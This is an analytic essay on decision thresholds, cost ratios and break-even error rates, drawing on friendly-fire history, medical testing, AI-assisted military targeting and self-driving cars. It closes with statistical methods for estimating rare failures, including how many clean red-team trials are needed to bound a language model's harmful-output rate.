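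Dean and Handley (2006) raise a similar concern in *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*, comparing soldiers to motorists who take more risks because seatbelts and airbags make them feel safer. Troops with better identification equipment may likewise become more aggressive, cancelling the reduction in friendly fire. In the example, part of that behaviour is right. It becomes a mistake when people loosen the threshold more than the better sensor justifies, and a friendly-fire count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

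### Rules of engagement as thresholds

Rules of engagement also set thresholds, though usually without numbers. Missing a hostile aircraft is far more dangerous for an aircraft carrier's defenders than for fighters with another layer of defence behind them. The carrier's defenders therefore have a lower cost ratio and a lower threshold, so they treat unknown aircraft as hostile while the fighters don't.

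The carrier's rule would be intolerable if most friends had no way to identify themselves. Suppose transponders first confirm 950 of the 1,000 friends in the example. That leaves 50 friends and 100 hostiles, so β falls from 200 to 10 with the cost ratio still at 20. The best threshold drops to 2.27, and the battery shoots about 0.6 friends while stopping 77 hostiles. The total cost halves to about 35. The other sensor is no more accurate than before, but it has far fewer friends to misidentify. The calculation assumes that the remaining 50 look no more hostile than the rest, which might not be true of a damaged aircraft returning home.

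A tank crew's threshold for firing can change within seconds. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Pentagon graph that plots a shooter's confidence that a target is hostile against their sense of danger. A crew that feels safe fires only when it is nearly certain that the target is hostile, while a crew in grave danger fires unless it is nearly certain that the target is friendly. The formula gives the same pattern. If firing on a friendly target is 20 times as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the crew needs to be 95 percent sure that the target is hostile. If the two errors are equally bad, 50 percent is enough, and if failing to fire is 20 times as bad, 5 percent is enough.

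This may help to explain an odd pattern in Army training data. Friendly fire becomes less likely as the range shortens and targets become easier to recognise, but it rises again at very short range. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the rise to the stress and confusion of close combat. In terms of the theory, the crew's threshold may fall faster than its view improves, although panic could also reduce d′. Similarly, in air-defence exercises, the most identification errors were made by crews of the shortest-range weapons, such as the Vulcan, an anti-aircraft gun that can't engage a jet until it is almost overhead.

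Thresholds can also be too low for the real danger. In many of the friendly-fire cases in the 1991 Gulf War, the crew fired quickly although it was in no immediate danger. American forces could see and shoot farther than the Iraqis, so hesitating was less dangerous for them than it would have been for an evenly matched army. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that stricter rules for firing might reduce total casualties in such wars, but it also cautions that a slower advance might have ruined the plan to encircle the Iraqi army.

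The air war shows that stricter rules can prevent friendly fire. Coalition air superiority was so complete that commanders could impose very restrictive rules, and no aircraft was lost to friendly fire. Some people alleged that these rules allowed an Iraqi fighter to escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department was uncertain, but thought that a surface-to-air missile had brought the jet down. If the allegation was right, the high threshold led to the loss of the jet.

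Dean and Handley warn that rules only guide people, and that whether someone fires depends more on the situation and the person than on the rules. A machine applies its threshold every time, whereas people in experiments usually adjust their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.

### Whether lives can have a cost ratio

Many people will object to the number 20. A false alarm might kill two pilots or 200 airline passengers, and a miss might kill a ship's crew. Announcing that one such disaster is as bad as 20 of another can seem indecent, and officials have obvious reasons not to put it in writing. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, says that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to state their ratio, or unaware that they have one.

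Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. Solving the formula for that ratio gives β divided by the number of friends per hostile. The neutral threshold in the example has a β of 1, and there are ten friends per hostile, so the implied ratio is one-tenth. An official who leaves the battery at that setting is acting as if it were better to shoot nine friends than to let one attacker through, which hardly anyone would defend if they saw it written down.

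Herzog did this calculation for 28 emergency physicians, using data from a study of how they sorted trauma patients. The implied ratios ran from 16 to 45 for the middle 90 percent of the distribution, so the balance between the two errors depended partly on which physician a patient saw.

The US Air Force found even more variation in the 1970s, when 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in metal specimens. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100 percent. Some of the spread came from differences in skill between bases, but nobody had given the technicians a common threshold.

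One standard method is to pick the threshold with the highest sum of hit rate and correct-rejection rate, which is equivalent to maximising Youden's index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this method implies a cost ratio, which depends on how common the condition is, even though the user doesn't explicitly choose one. In the 1,100-contact example, the method selects the neutral threshold, at which 67 friends die. Scurich and colleagues use the same sum to find an "optimal" cutoff in the introductory part of their report, but later say that choosing a threshold requires careful thought about costs.

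Another method is to fix one error rate, such as no more than one false alarm per thousand friends, and accept the misses that follow. This rule is easy to explain and enforce. In the example it puts the threshold at 3.09 and implies a cost ratio of about 12, which is reasonable. But the value judgement it implies depends on the number of hostiles. If that number rose from 100 to 1,000, the implied ratio would be about 118, and if it fell to 10, the ratio would be about 1.2.

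The reply answers only part of the objection. Someone who guessed at a threshold without knowing d′ or the base rate wasn't weighing lives carefully, so the implied ratio shows what they did, but not necessarily what they value. The formula also gives the first friendly loss the same weight as the twentieth, and ignores whether the victims were soldiers who had accepted some risk or passengers who hadn't.

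A commander might also believe that no number of stopped attackers could justify shooting down an airliner. If that means accepting no risk of shooting one down, the cost ratio is infinite and the system must never fire, because a bell curve never reaches zero. If it means never knowingly shooting one down, the commander can still accept a small risk of a mistake, and has to decide how small. Armed forces that use air defences have already accepted some of this risk.

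The objection justifies debate about the ratio and who gets to set it, but the ratio should still be stated. Scurich and colleagues call the choice "an inherently subjective value judgment" and say that it is already made implicitly in aviation security, on terms that some of those affected might reject. A written range, such as 10 to 40, would give those people something to dispute and would be precise enough to set the threshold in the example at little extra cost.

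### Why a threshold stops working when the base rate changes

The right threshold can depend on where the system is used, even if everyone agrees on the cost ratio. Suppose the battery in the example moves to a quieter sector, where it meets 1,000 friends and only 10 hostiles. At the old threshold of 3.27, it still shoots about 0.5 friends but now stops only four attackers. The total cost is 17, compared with 10 for never firing, so a system that was useful in the old sector is worse than no system in the new one. Raising the threshold to 4.03, the best value for the new sector, reduces the cost to 9.

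The opposite happens in a mass attack. With 1,000 friends and 1,000 hostiles, the old threshold lets 605 attackers through, for a total cost of 616. If the threshold were lowered to 2.50, the system would let 308 through and shoot about six friends, for a total cost of 433. In both cases the sensor and the cost ratio are unchanged.

This mistake happened with early HIV tests. Manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood, then left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues cite estimates of 30 infected people per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors, 150 among military recruits and 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of errors had been the same in every group, the best β would have ranged from about 3,000 for the blood donors to close to 1 for the clinic visitors. The consequences also differed, since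 discarding a pint of good blood is much less serious than telling a healthy person that they may have HIV.

When a test looks for something very rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the test sounds accurate. US aviation officials once considered a luggage scanner that would detect 95 percent of plastic explosives and give false alarms on 5 percent of harmless bags. An analyst estimated that, because bombs are so rare, the scanner would produce 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. The problem was less extreme in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where there were about 4,600 aircraft sorties for every ballistic missile attack.

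A classifier that outputs probabilities has the same problem, because its probabilities usually reflect the mix of examples in its training data. If half of those examples were hostile but only one in a hundred contacts in the field is hostile, correcting for that difference alone lowers an output of 95 percent to about 16 percent.

Adjusting the threshold requires a current estimate of the base rate, and that estimate can be wrong. The crew of the USS Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If the operators in the example believed there was only one friend for every 100 hostiles, the formula would put their threshold at 0.96, and about one in six friendly contacts would score above it.

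## Add up benefit and harm against the alternative

Even at its best threshold, a system can do more harm than good. Finding out whether it does requires adding up its benefits and harms and comparing the result with what would happen without it.

### The total-casualties curve

The Office of Technology Assessment graphed the tradeoff between friendly fire and hesitation in 1993. The horizontal axis runs from no precautions against friendly fire to overly strict ones, and total losses form a U. At the lowest point, slightly stricter rules would cause as many deaths as they prevented. The graph has no numbers, and a commander can't use it to find out which side of the lowest point an army is on.

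According to a footnote in the same study, infantry often attacked close behind their own artillery barrage because the shells kept the defenders from firing until the last moment. A former battalion operations officer in Vietnam said that he and others commonly accepted casualties of up to 5 percent from their own guns. They expected to lose another 5 percent to the enemy, compared with 15 percent if the barrage stopped too early. For an attacking force of 200, that is 20 casualties instead of 30.

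Friendly fire causes half of the casualties in the better plan and none in the worse one, so an army that chose the plan with the smaller share of friendly-fire casualties would suffer more casualties overall. The percentages are one officer's rule of thumb. French troops in the First World War reportedly said that infantry who lost less than 10 percent to their own artillery weren't following the barrage closely enough.

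Hesitation did visible harm at the Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942. The American admiral, Scott, feared that his ships were hitting each other and ordered them to cease fire. He had good reason, since American cruisers had very probably just shelled one of their own destroyers. But the guns were silent for four minutes, and each of his light cruisers had been firing about 150 rounds a minute. Scott also had his ships flash their recognition lights, which gave away their positions. The Japanese commander had been reluctant to shoot back because he thought his attackers were Japanese, and he could tell from the lights that they were not.

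An enemy can also exploit caution. In January 1945, German tank crews near Osheim waited to fire until an American barrage began, so that the Americans would think their own shells were falling short. The Americans stopped the barrage, and their division later ruled that gunners should finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks this rule may have caused friendly fire later.

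Some precautions seem to avoid the tradeoff. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes changes that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made from 2009. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery, and studied normal daily life in an area so that they would be less likely to mistake it for an attack. Civilian casualties fell, and the changes did not appear to hinder the missions or raise the force's own casualties. CNA attributes this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure.

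In signal detection terms, those changes probably worked more like a better sensor than a stricter threshold. The finding of "no apparent cost" doesn't rule out an undetected one, and it concerns civilians rather than friendly troops. Still, it makes sense to look for such precautions before accepting more enemy fire to reduce friendly fire.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that each use of a system gains an average of v over the alternative. This average includes ordinary errors but leaves out catastrophic ones, which happen in a share p of uses and cost L each. The average result of one use is then v − p × L, which is positive only if

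p < v ÷ L

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If a system saves one life per hundred uses and a catastrophic error kills 50 people, the break-even rate is 0.01 ÷ 50, or one error in 5,000 uses. At one error in 10,000 uses, the system is worth having, but the errors cancel half of its apparent value.

The gain and the loss have to be in the same unit, which again requires a cost ratio. If the alternative also makes catastrophic errors, p should be the difference between the two rates. The rule treats 50 deaths in one disaster as 50 times as bad as one death. People who think large disasters deserve extra weight will want to set the limit lower.

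### Confident errors

In the example with 1,100 contacts, the battery's best threshold reduces total harm to about 71 units, compared with 100 if it never fires. Each friend shot adds 20 units, so about 1.4 additional friendly losses would cancel the gain of about 29. With 1,000 friendly contacts, the break-even rate for these additional errors is about 0.14 percent, or 1 in 700.

The figure of 71 already includes the ordinary false alarms that the bell curve predicts, when a friend's score happens to exceed the threshold. It doesn't include confident errors, which no practical threshold stops. These usually come from a fault before the scoring that makes the evidence look strongly hostile, rather than from the random variation in the bell curve. For example, the system may have matched a contact with another aircraft's data, or its reference library may have a gap like the one that led Shaya's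 networks to name the wrong vehicle.

Raising the threshold is the obvious response to a disaster, but it can let almost every attacker through. Suppose the friendly jet scored 6. To spare it, the owners would have to set the threshold above 6, which is three standard deviations above the centre of the hostile curve. Only about one hostile contact in 740 scores that high.

If confident errors are equally common at either threshold, a smaller increase is worse than no increase against these errors, as the following costs show.

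| Confident errors per 1,000 friends | Total cost at 3.27 | Total cost at 4.27 | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 91 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 130 | 100 |

At the stricter threshold, the battery stops only about ten attackers but makes the same confident errors, so the break-even rate falls from 1 in 700 to about 1 in 2,000. The best threshold is still 3.27, and if confident errors are too common at that setting, the owners should switch the battery off.

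A separate source of evidence can help where a threshold can't. If transponders confirm 950 of the 1,000 friends, as in the earlier version of the example, the total harm falls to about 35 and the gain rises to 65. The battery could then make confident errors on about 1 in 15 of the remaining 50 friends before it lost its value. This assumes that the battery never fires on a confirmed friend, and that whatever confuses the classifier doesn't also affect the transponder check. On the Gettysburg, the ship's own identification equipment had failed, so all friendly aircraft lost that protection at once.

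The cost ratio also matters more for deciding whether to approve the battery than for setting the threshold. A range of 10 to 40 was precise enough to set the threshold at little extra cost. But with the best threshold for each ratio, the break-even rate for confident errors is about 1 in 270 at a ratio of 10 and 1 in 1,900 at a ratio of 40. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who favours a ratio of 20 should approve the battery, while someone who favours 40 should reject it.

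### Net benefit

Medical researchers do a similar sum when they judge whether a test is worth using. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (hits ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × w

Here n is the total number of people tested, and w is the weight of one false alarm relative to one hit. It equals p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability at which a doctor would be undecided about whether to act. A doctor who would order up to ten biopsies to find one cancer has a p of 10 percent and a w of one-ninth, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

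For the battery, the cost ratio of 20 corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent and a w of 20. At this ratio, the battery stops 39.5 hostiles and shoots 0.54 friends, so its net benefit is (39.5 − 10.9) ÷ 1,100, or about 0.026. That means 1,000 contacts give the same benefit as stopping 26 attackers without shooting any friends. The net benefit is −0.14 at the most accurate threshold, 2.27, and −18 if the battery fires at everything.

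Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of probabilities on a decision curve. People who disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other can each find the probability that matches their view and see whether the system is worth using. Sometimes the system has a higher net benefit than the alternative across the whole range that anyone would defend, and then they don't have to settle the disagreement.

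A net benefit of zero is equivalent to doing nothing. That is the right comparison for a new test that replaces nothing, but an automated battery may replace a crew that already stops some attackers. In that case, the crew's net benefit has to be subtracted from the machine's. The formula also counts only the errors in the available data. If a trial includes 500 friendly aircraft and no confident errors, the calculated net benefit will be the same whether the true rate of such errors is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

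### Failure, harm and severity

A wrong label harms nobody until someone or something acts on it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore split the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The middle term depends on how automated the system is. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the chance that a wrong output takes effect, if every wrong output that takes effect does harm. This makes the term easier to measure, since engineers can test how quickly people notice a fault and whether they can stop the system in time. Srivastava and Sah score automation from 0 to 1 on three features: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. The overall score is the highest of the three, because one weak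 point can be enough for a failure to take effect, so a system that needs human approval can still score close to 1 if nobody would notice its errors.

Suppose the battery confidently mislabels five of every 1,000 friends. If it fired on all five, the loss would be 100 units, more than the 29 it gains. The battery breaks even at 1.4 such firings per 1,000 friends, so a crew reviewing the labels would have to catch about 71 percent of these errors.

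But a crew that hesitates over bad labels will probably hesitate over some good ones too. If the review also reduces the battery's hits by a quarter, the gain falls to about 19 units, and the crew has to catch 81 percent of the errors for the battery to break even. The three-part formula covers only the loss, so it leaves out this effect. Srivastava and Sah add the cost of oversight in a separate formula, where a military user would need to count the missed attackers.

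The split also assumes that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. According to the paper, automation could lower the failure rate, because people may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or raise it, because the system may handle more cases and run into more unusual ones.

Its main example shows how easily the first term can be misestimated. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90 percent chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of about 98 percent for each software release. The formula is sound, but this calculation treats a loss that happened once as the average loss over many releases, and a single disaster can't establish the failure rate. If the true probability was 1 in 1,000, the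 expected loss was about $450,000 per release, and the firm should have been willing to spend far less on each release to prevent it.

### What people do without the system

Human crews also make confident errors. In May 1941, British torpedo bombers searching for the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield. The two ships looked nothing alike, but the crews were expecting the Bismarck. The Sheffield survived by dodging the torpedoes.

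According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case in 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which they had come under attack. Attacks had come every day of the previous week. One of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were girls using metal sickles to cut grass for their animals and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

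CNA also attributes 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to friendly fire. That is 17 percent, up from 11 percent in the preliminary count. A machine's errors should be compared with human errors rather than with zero, but the human error rate is uncertain.

Suppose the crew in the example works without the machine, with a sensitivity of 2.5 and its best threshold. Its total harm is about 88 units, so the machine's advantage is only 17 units, and the break-even rate for the machine's confident errors falls to about 1 in 1,200. If the crew also makes confident errors on 1 friend in 2,000, its total harm rises to 98 units, and the machine's break-even rate rises to about 1 in 740.

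The machine should be compared with the best available alternative, so that a very bad crew does not make it look better than it is. If the crew's confident errors affected 1 friend in 1,000, its total harm would be about 108, which is worse than never firing. The machine would then have to do better than never firing, and its limit would again be 1 in 700.

The best alternative may also be cheaper than a classifier. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that multimillion-dollar American tanks did not have compasses, because a simple magnetic one doesn't work inside a 60-ton steel box. Better navigation and radios reduce friendly fire and also help units fight, while an identification device does little besides reduce friendly fire. The office therefore recommended counting only part of the cost of a radio or navigation system as friendly-fire prevention when comparing it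 with an identification device. The Afghan reforms changed procedures, and a new targeting system should have to improve on crews that have already made such changes.

CNA recommends comparing the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It suggests that if the autonomous weapon's rate is lower, using that weapon might even count as a "feasible precaution", the legal term for steps that armed forces must take to spare civilians. This is the strongest case for such a weapon, but it requires both rates from similar missions.

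### When a system leads to more strikes

A lower error rate can still result in more deaths. If a system halves the number of civilians killed per strike, and its users carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by half.

That doesn't automatically make the system harmful, since extra strikes may also prevent harm. The number of uses cancels out of the break-even formula if the average gain per use stays the same. But the average gain may fall, because commanders usually attack the most important targets first. The hundredth strike may achieve less than the tenth while endangering just as many civilians, so the benefit and harm of the extra strikes need to be added up separately.

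Advocates of AI-assisted targeting count the higher volume of decisions as a benefit. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, a US intelligence chief says that Project Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and that a team of 20 using it has outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At 1,000 decisions an hour, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an error every ten hours on average.

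Alleged US strikes in Somalia allow a rough comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study published with The Intercept, dates the arrival to December 2017, based on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from its figures.

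| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose along with the number of strikes, so this isn't a case of a safer system doing more harm because it was used more. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for about 19. Keeping deaths at 25 over 153 strikes would have required the rate to fall by 58 percent from its earlier level.

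The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of this. It has no control group, and Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, so neither can serve as one. The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions requiring near certainty that a strike would hit its target and spare civilians. The looser rules covered about nine months of the first period and all of the second. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

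The numbers have weaknesses too. One strike in seven is only about nine strikes in the earlier period, so a single very deadly one could change the rate a lot. Airwars also has to work out who carried out each attack. A commentary in Hiiraan Online calls Airwars' Somalia data an important source but warns that broad inclusion criteria risk blaming the United States for strikes by others. The criteria seem to matter, since Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions, yet the minimum figures for these four years alone add up to 104. The study probably includes alleged strikes that the narrower estimate leaves out.

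Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, contains no figures. The civilian death counts fit Shabibi's conclusion that nothing shows Maven reduced harm, but they are also too weak to show that it increased harm. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses, and what the additional strikes achieved, which the death counts don't measure.

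### What often gets left out

A common mistake is to measure the benefit in tests and the harm in the field. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, puts the detection accuracy of the first Maven models below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, which supplied the first training footage. But someone who estimated the benefit from results in familiar terrain would expect many more correct detections in new terrain than the models made. In the example, if the battery stopped 20 attackers in the field instead of the 40 it stopped in trials, the gain would fall from 29 units to about 9, and the break-even rate for confident errors would fall from 1 in 700 to about 1 in 2,300.

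Good equipment can give a misleading picture of a system's safety, as it did with drones in Afghanistan. They had high-resolution cameras and precise weapons, yet CNA reports that their rate of civilian-casualty incidents there was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA blames the way forces used them, including a complicated command structure and poor information sharing, and notes that the result is specific to that time and setting. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that there were children with a convoy, but the troops deciding whether to attack never heard this, a failure that a test of the camera alone would not have revealed. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

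An evaluation will also leave out harm in the field, however great, if nobody records whether the system was involved. A US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. The US military accepted that it had killed a civilian, and one of its officials had said that AI helped to identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described.

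The harm caused by hesitation is easy to omit because it doesn't appear in a friendly-fire count. Some of it follows false alarms that lead to friendly fire. An Army list of the effects of such incidents, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, includes units becoming reluctant to operate in poor visibility or to call for supporting fire, and leaders beginning to doubt themselves. Shooting a friend therefore does more harm than the immediate casualties, and counting only those casualties makes a system look too good. Hesitation also leads to misses, as when attackers get through because a crew waited for confirmation. If these are left out, extra precautions look less harmful than they are.

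The total-casualties curve counts only soldiers on one's own side. If the people a system might mistake for enemies include civilians, counting their deaths moves the lowest point of the curve towards stricter precautions. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, notes that the law of war already requires armed forces to weigh the risk to noncombatants against the risk to the mission. They can't do this well without a count of civilian casualties. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It still publishes the number of strikes, but outsiders have to rely on local reports to learn about the harm.

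## Estimate how often the rare error happens

The battery in the example is worth having only if it makes confident errors on fewer than about 1 in 700 friendly contacts. Its owners have to estimate its error rate before it enters service, from trials in which the error may never happen.

### What a clean trial proves

If the true rate is p, the battery has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one friendly contact without the error, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent contacts. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would allow such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

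(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that its rate is below 1 in 700, the battery needs 3 × 700 = 2,100 friendly contacts without a confident error. A trial with 500 friendly aircraft and no such errors only shows that the rate is below about 1 in 167, and that upper bound is more than four times the break-even rate.

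"95 percent confidence" means that a battery that makes confident errors at exactly the break-even rate would pass the test 5 percent of the time. A battery that passes does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low error rate was before the test.

Good systems can fail this test too. A battery with half the break-even rate, 1 in 1,400, would complete 2,100 contacts without an error only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the break-even rate would still fail about one trial in four. Owners who expect an error or two can plan a longer trial. One error in about 3,300 contacts, or two in 4,400, gives the same assurance as none in 2,100. They have to choose the length in advance, because someone who keeps extending a failed trial until it passes will approve bad systems more than 5 percent of the time.

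Ordinary false alarms make confident errors harder to count. At its best threshold, the battery shoots about one friend in 1,800 even if it never makes a confident error, so it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through 2,100 contacts without shooting a friend. Investigators would have to examine each false alarm to decide whether its score landed just above the threshold by chance or came from a fault.

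### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The 5 percent standard is a convention that does not depend on how bad a wrong approval would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead derives a sample size from the costs. A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.

The evaluator weighs whether the system fails at a worrying rate, p, or at an acceptable rate, which Kaur sets at p/2. The evaluator starts with some odds that the system is unsafe, and each trial without a failure multiplies those odds by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2), a number slightly below 1. If an unsafe deployment is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, deployment makes sense once the odds fall to 1/L.

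Kaur's main example is a regulator who begins with even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay. The clean trials then have to reduce the odds 100-fold, which takes

n ≈ ln 100 ÷ (p × ½) ≈ 9.2 ÷ p

The table compares the two rules. Kaur gives the figures for every rate except 1 in 700, which comes from the same formulas.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, rule of three | Clean trials, Kaur's regulator |
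|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 700 | 2,096 | 6,441 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

With the 20-fold reduction implied by a 5 percent standard and an acceptable rate of zero, Kaur's formula becomes ln 20 ÷ p, which is the rule of three. The regulator needs about three times as many trials as that. A 100-fold reduction takes about one and a half times as many trials as a 20-fold reduction, and telling p apart from half of p takes twice as many as telling it apart from zero.

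L compares a mistaken approval of the whole system with a mistaken delay, whereas the cost ratio that sets the battery's threshold compares one false alarm with one miss. A delay can be very harmful in a war, which would lower L and shorten the trial.

The starting odds affect the number of clean contacts needed less than the error rate being ruled out does. For a rate of 1 in 700 and the same L, an evaluator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the battery is unsafe needs about 3,400 clean contacts, and one who thinks there is a 90 percent chance needs about 9,500. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean contacts.

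The trial becomes impractical when errors are very rare. Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent trials, which is too few for the last row of the table, and argues that evaluators should then ask for other kinds of evidence instead of a larger test set. The largest of the eight AI safety test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A run with no errors on it would put the error rate below 1 in 701, which is just low enough for the battery but far too high for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

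### Life-critical software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into these limits long before current AI systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that measuring such reliability statistically would take impractical amounts of testing. Aviation authorities commonly want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of testing on 1,000 computers at once. The paper also examined models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these models do not avoid the problem.

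In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

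Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

The distance alone isn't enough to pass RAND's test, which also required that nobody die. Waymo's headline figures, which combine deaths with serious injuries, imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even allowing for chance, three crashes in 271 million miles puts the rate below about a seventh of the human one. This is strong evidence because serious crashes happen often enough to measure. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo matched human drivers. Deaths are much rarer, so the same mileage is much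 weaker evidence about them.

It is also hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles because Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Counting all of those miles assumes that no update made the cars worse, but discarding them would mean starting again after every update. A sensible estimate counts some of them, and how many depends on what the updates changed.

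### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Random trials are inefficient when the error is rare, because nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling concentrates on the dangerous cases, then corrects for how rarely they occur. Suppose 1 friendly aircraft in 100 has a failed transponder, and the battery misidentifies 1 in 10 of those. A random trial of 300 friendly aircraft would include about three with failed transponders and probably produce no errors. A trial of 300 with all their transponders switched off would produce about 30 errors. Multiplying the measured rate of 1 in 10 by the 1-in-100 share shows that failed transponders add 1 in 1,000 to the overall error rate.

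The correction works only if the testers have thought of the dangerous case and know how common it is. If transponders fail in 1 aircraft in 20 instead, the contribution is 1 in 200 and the battery isn't worth having.

In Kaur's example, a skilled red team runs a testing campaign that makes 90 percent of unsafe systems fail but only 10 percent of safe ones. Surviving one such campaign is as much evidence of a system's safety as about 4,400 clean passive trials at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented, and testers would need a known unsafe system to measure the first. Kaur also warns against counting each attempt within a campaign as a separate trial, because a tester who learns from every attempt is carrying out one long trial.

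### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close each pass came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that information to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses once still has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate that probability for every question in a test set and use it as a risk score.

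They then put the ten highest scores on a double-logarithmic scale, −log(−log p). For many distributions, these scores form nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line from the riskiest question in 900 to the riskiest in 90,000 gives a forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the test.

At that size, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 percent when the comparison included test sets as small as 100 questions. Forecasts this rough may not be enough to decide an approval, though they are impressive for something nobody has seen. If the forecast for the battery were 1 in 2,000, an error of up to a factor of ten would mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, a range that includes the break-even rate.

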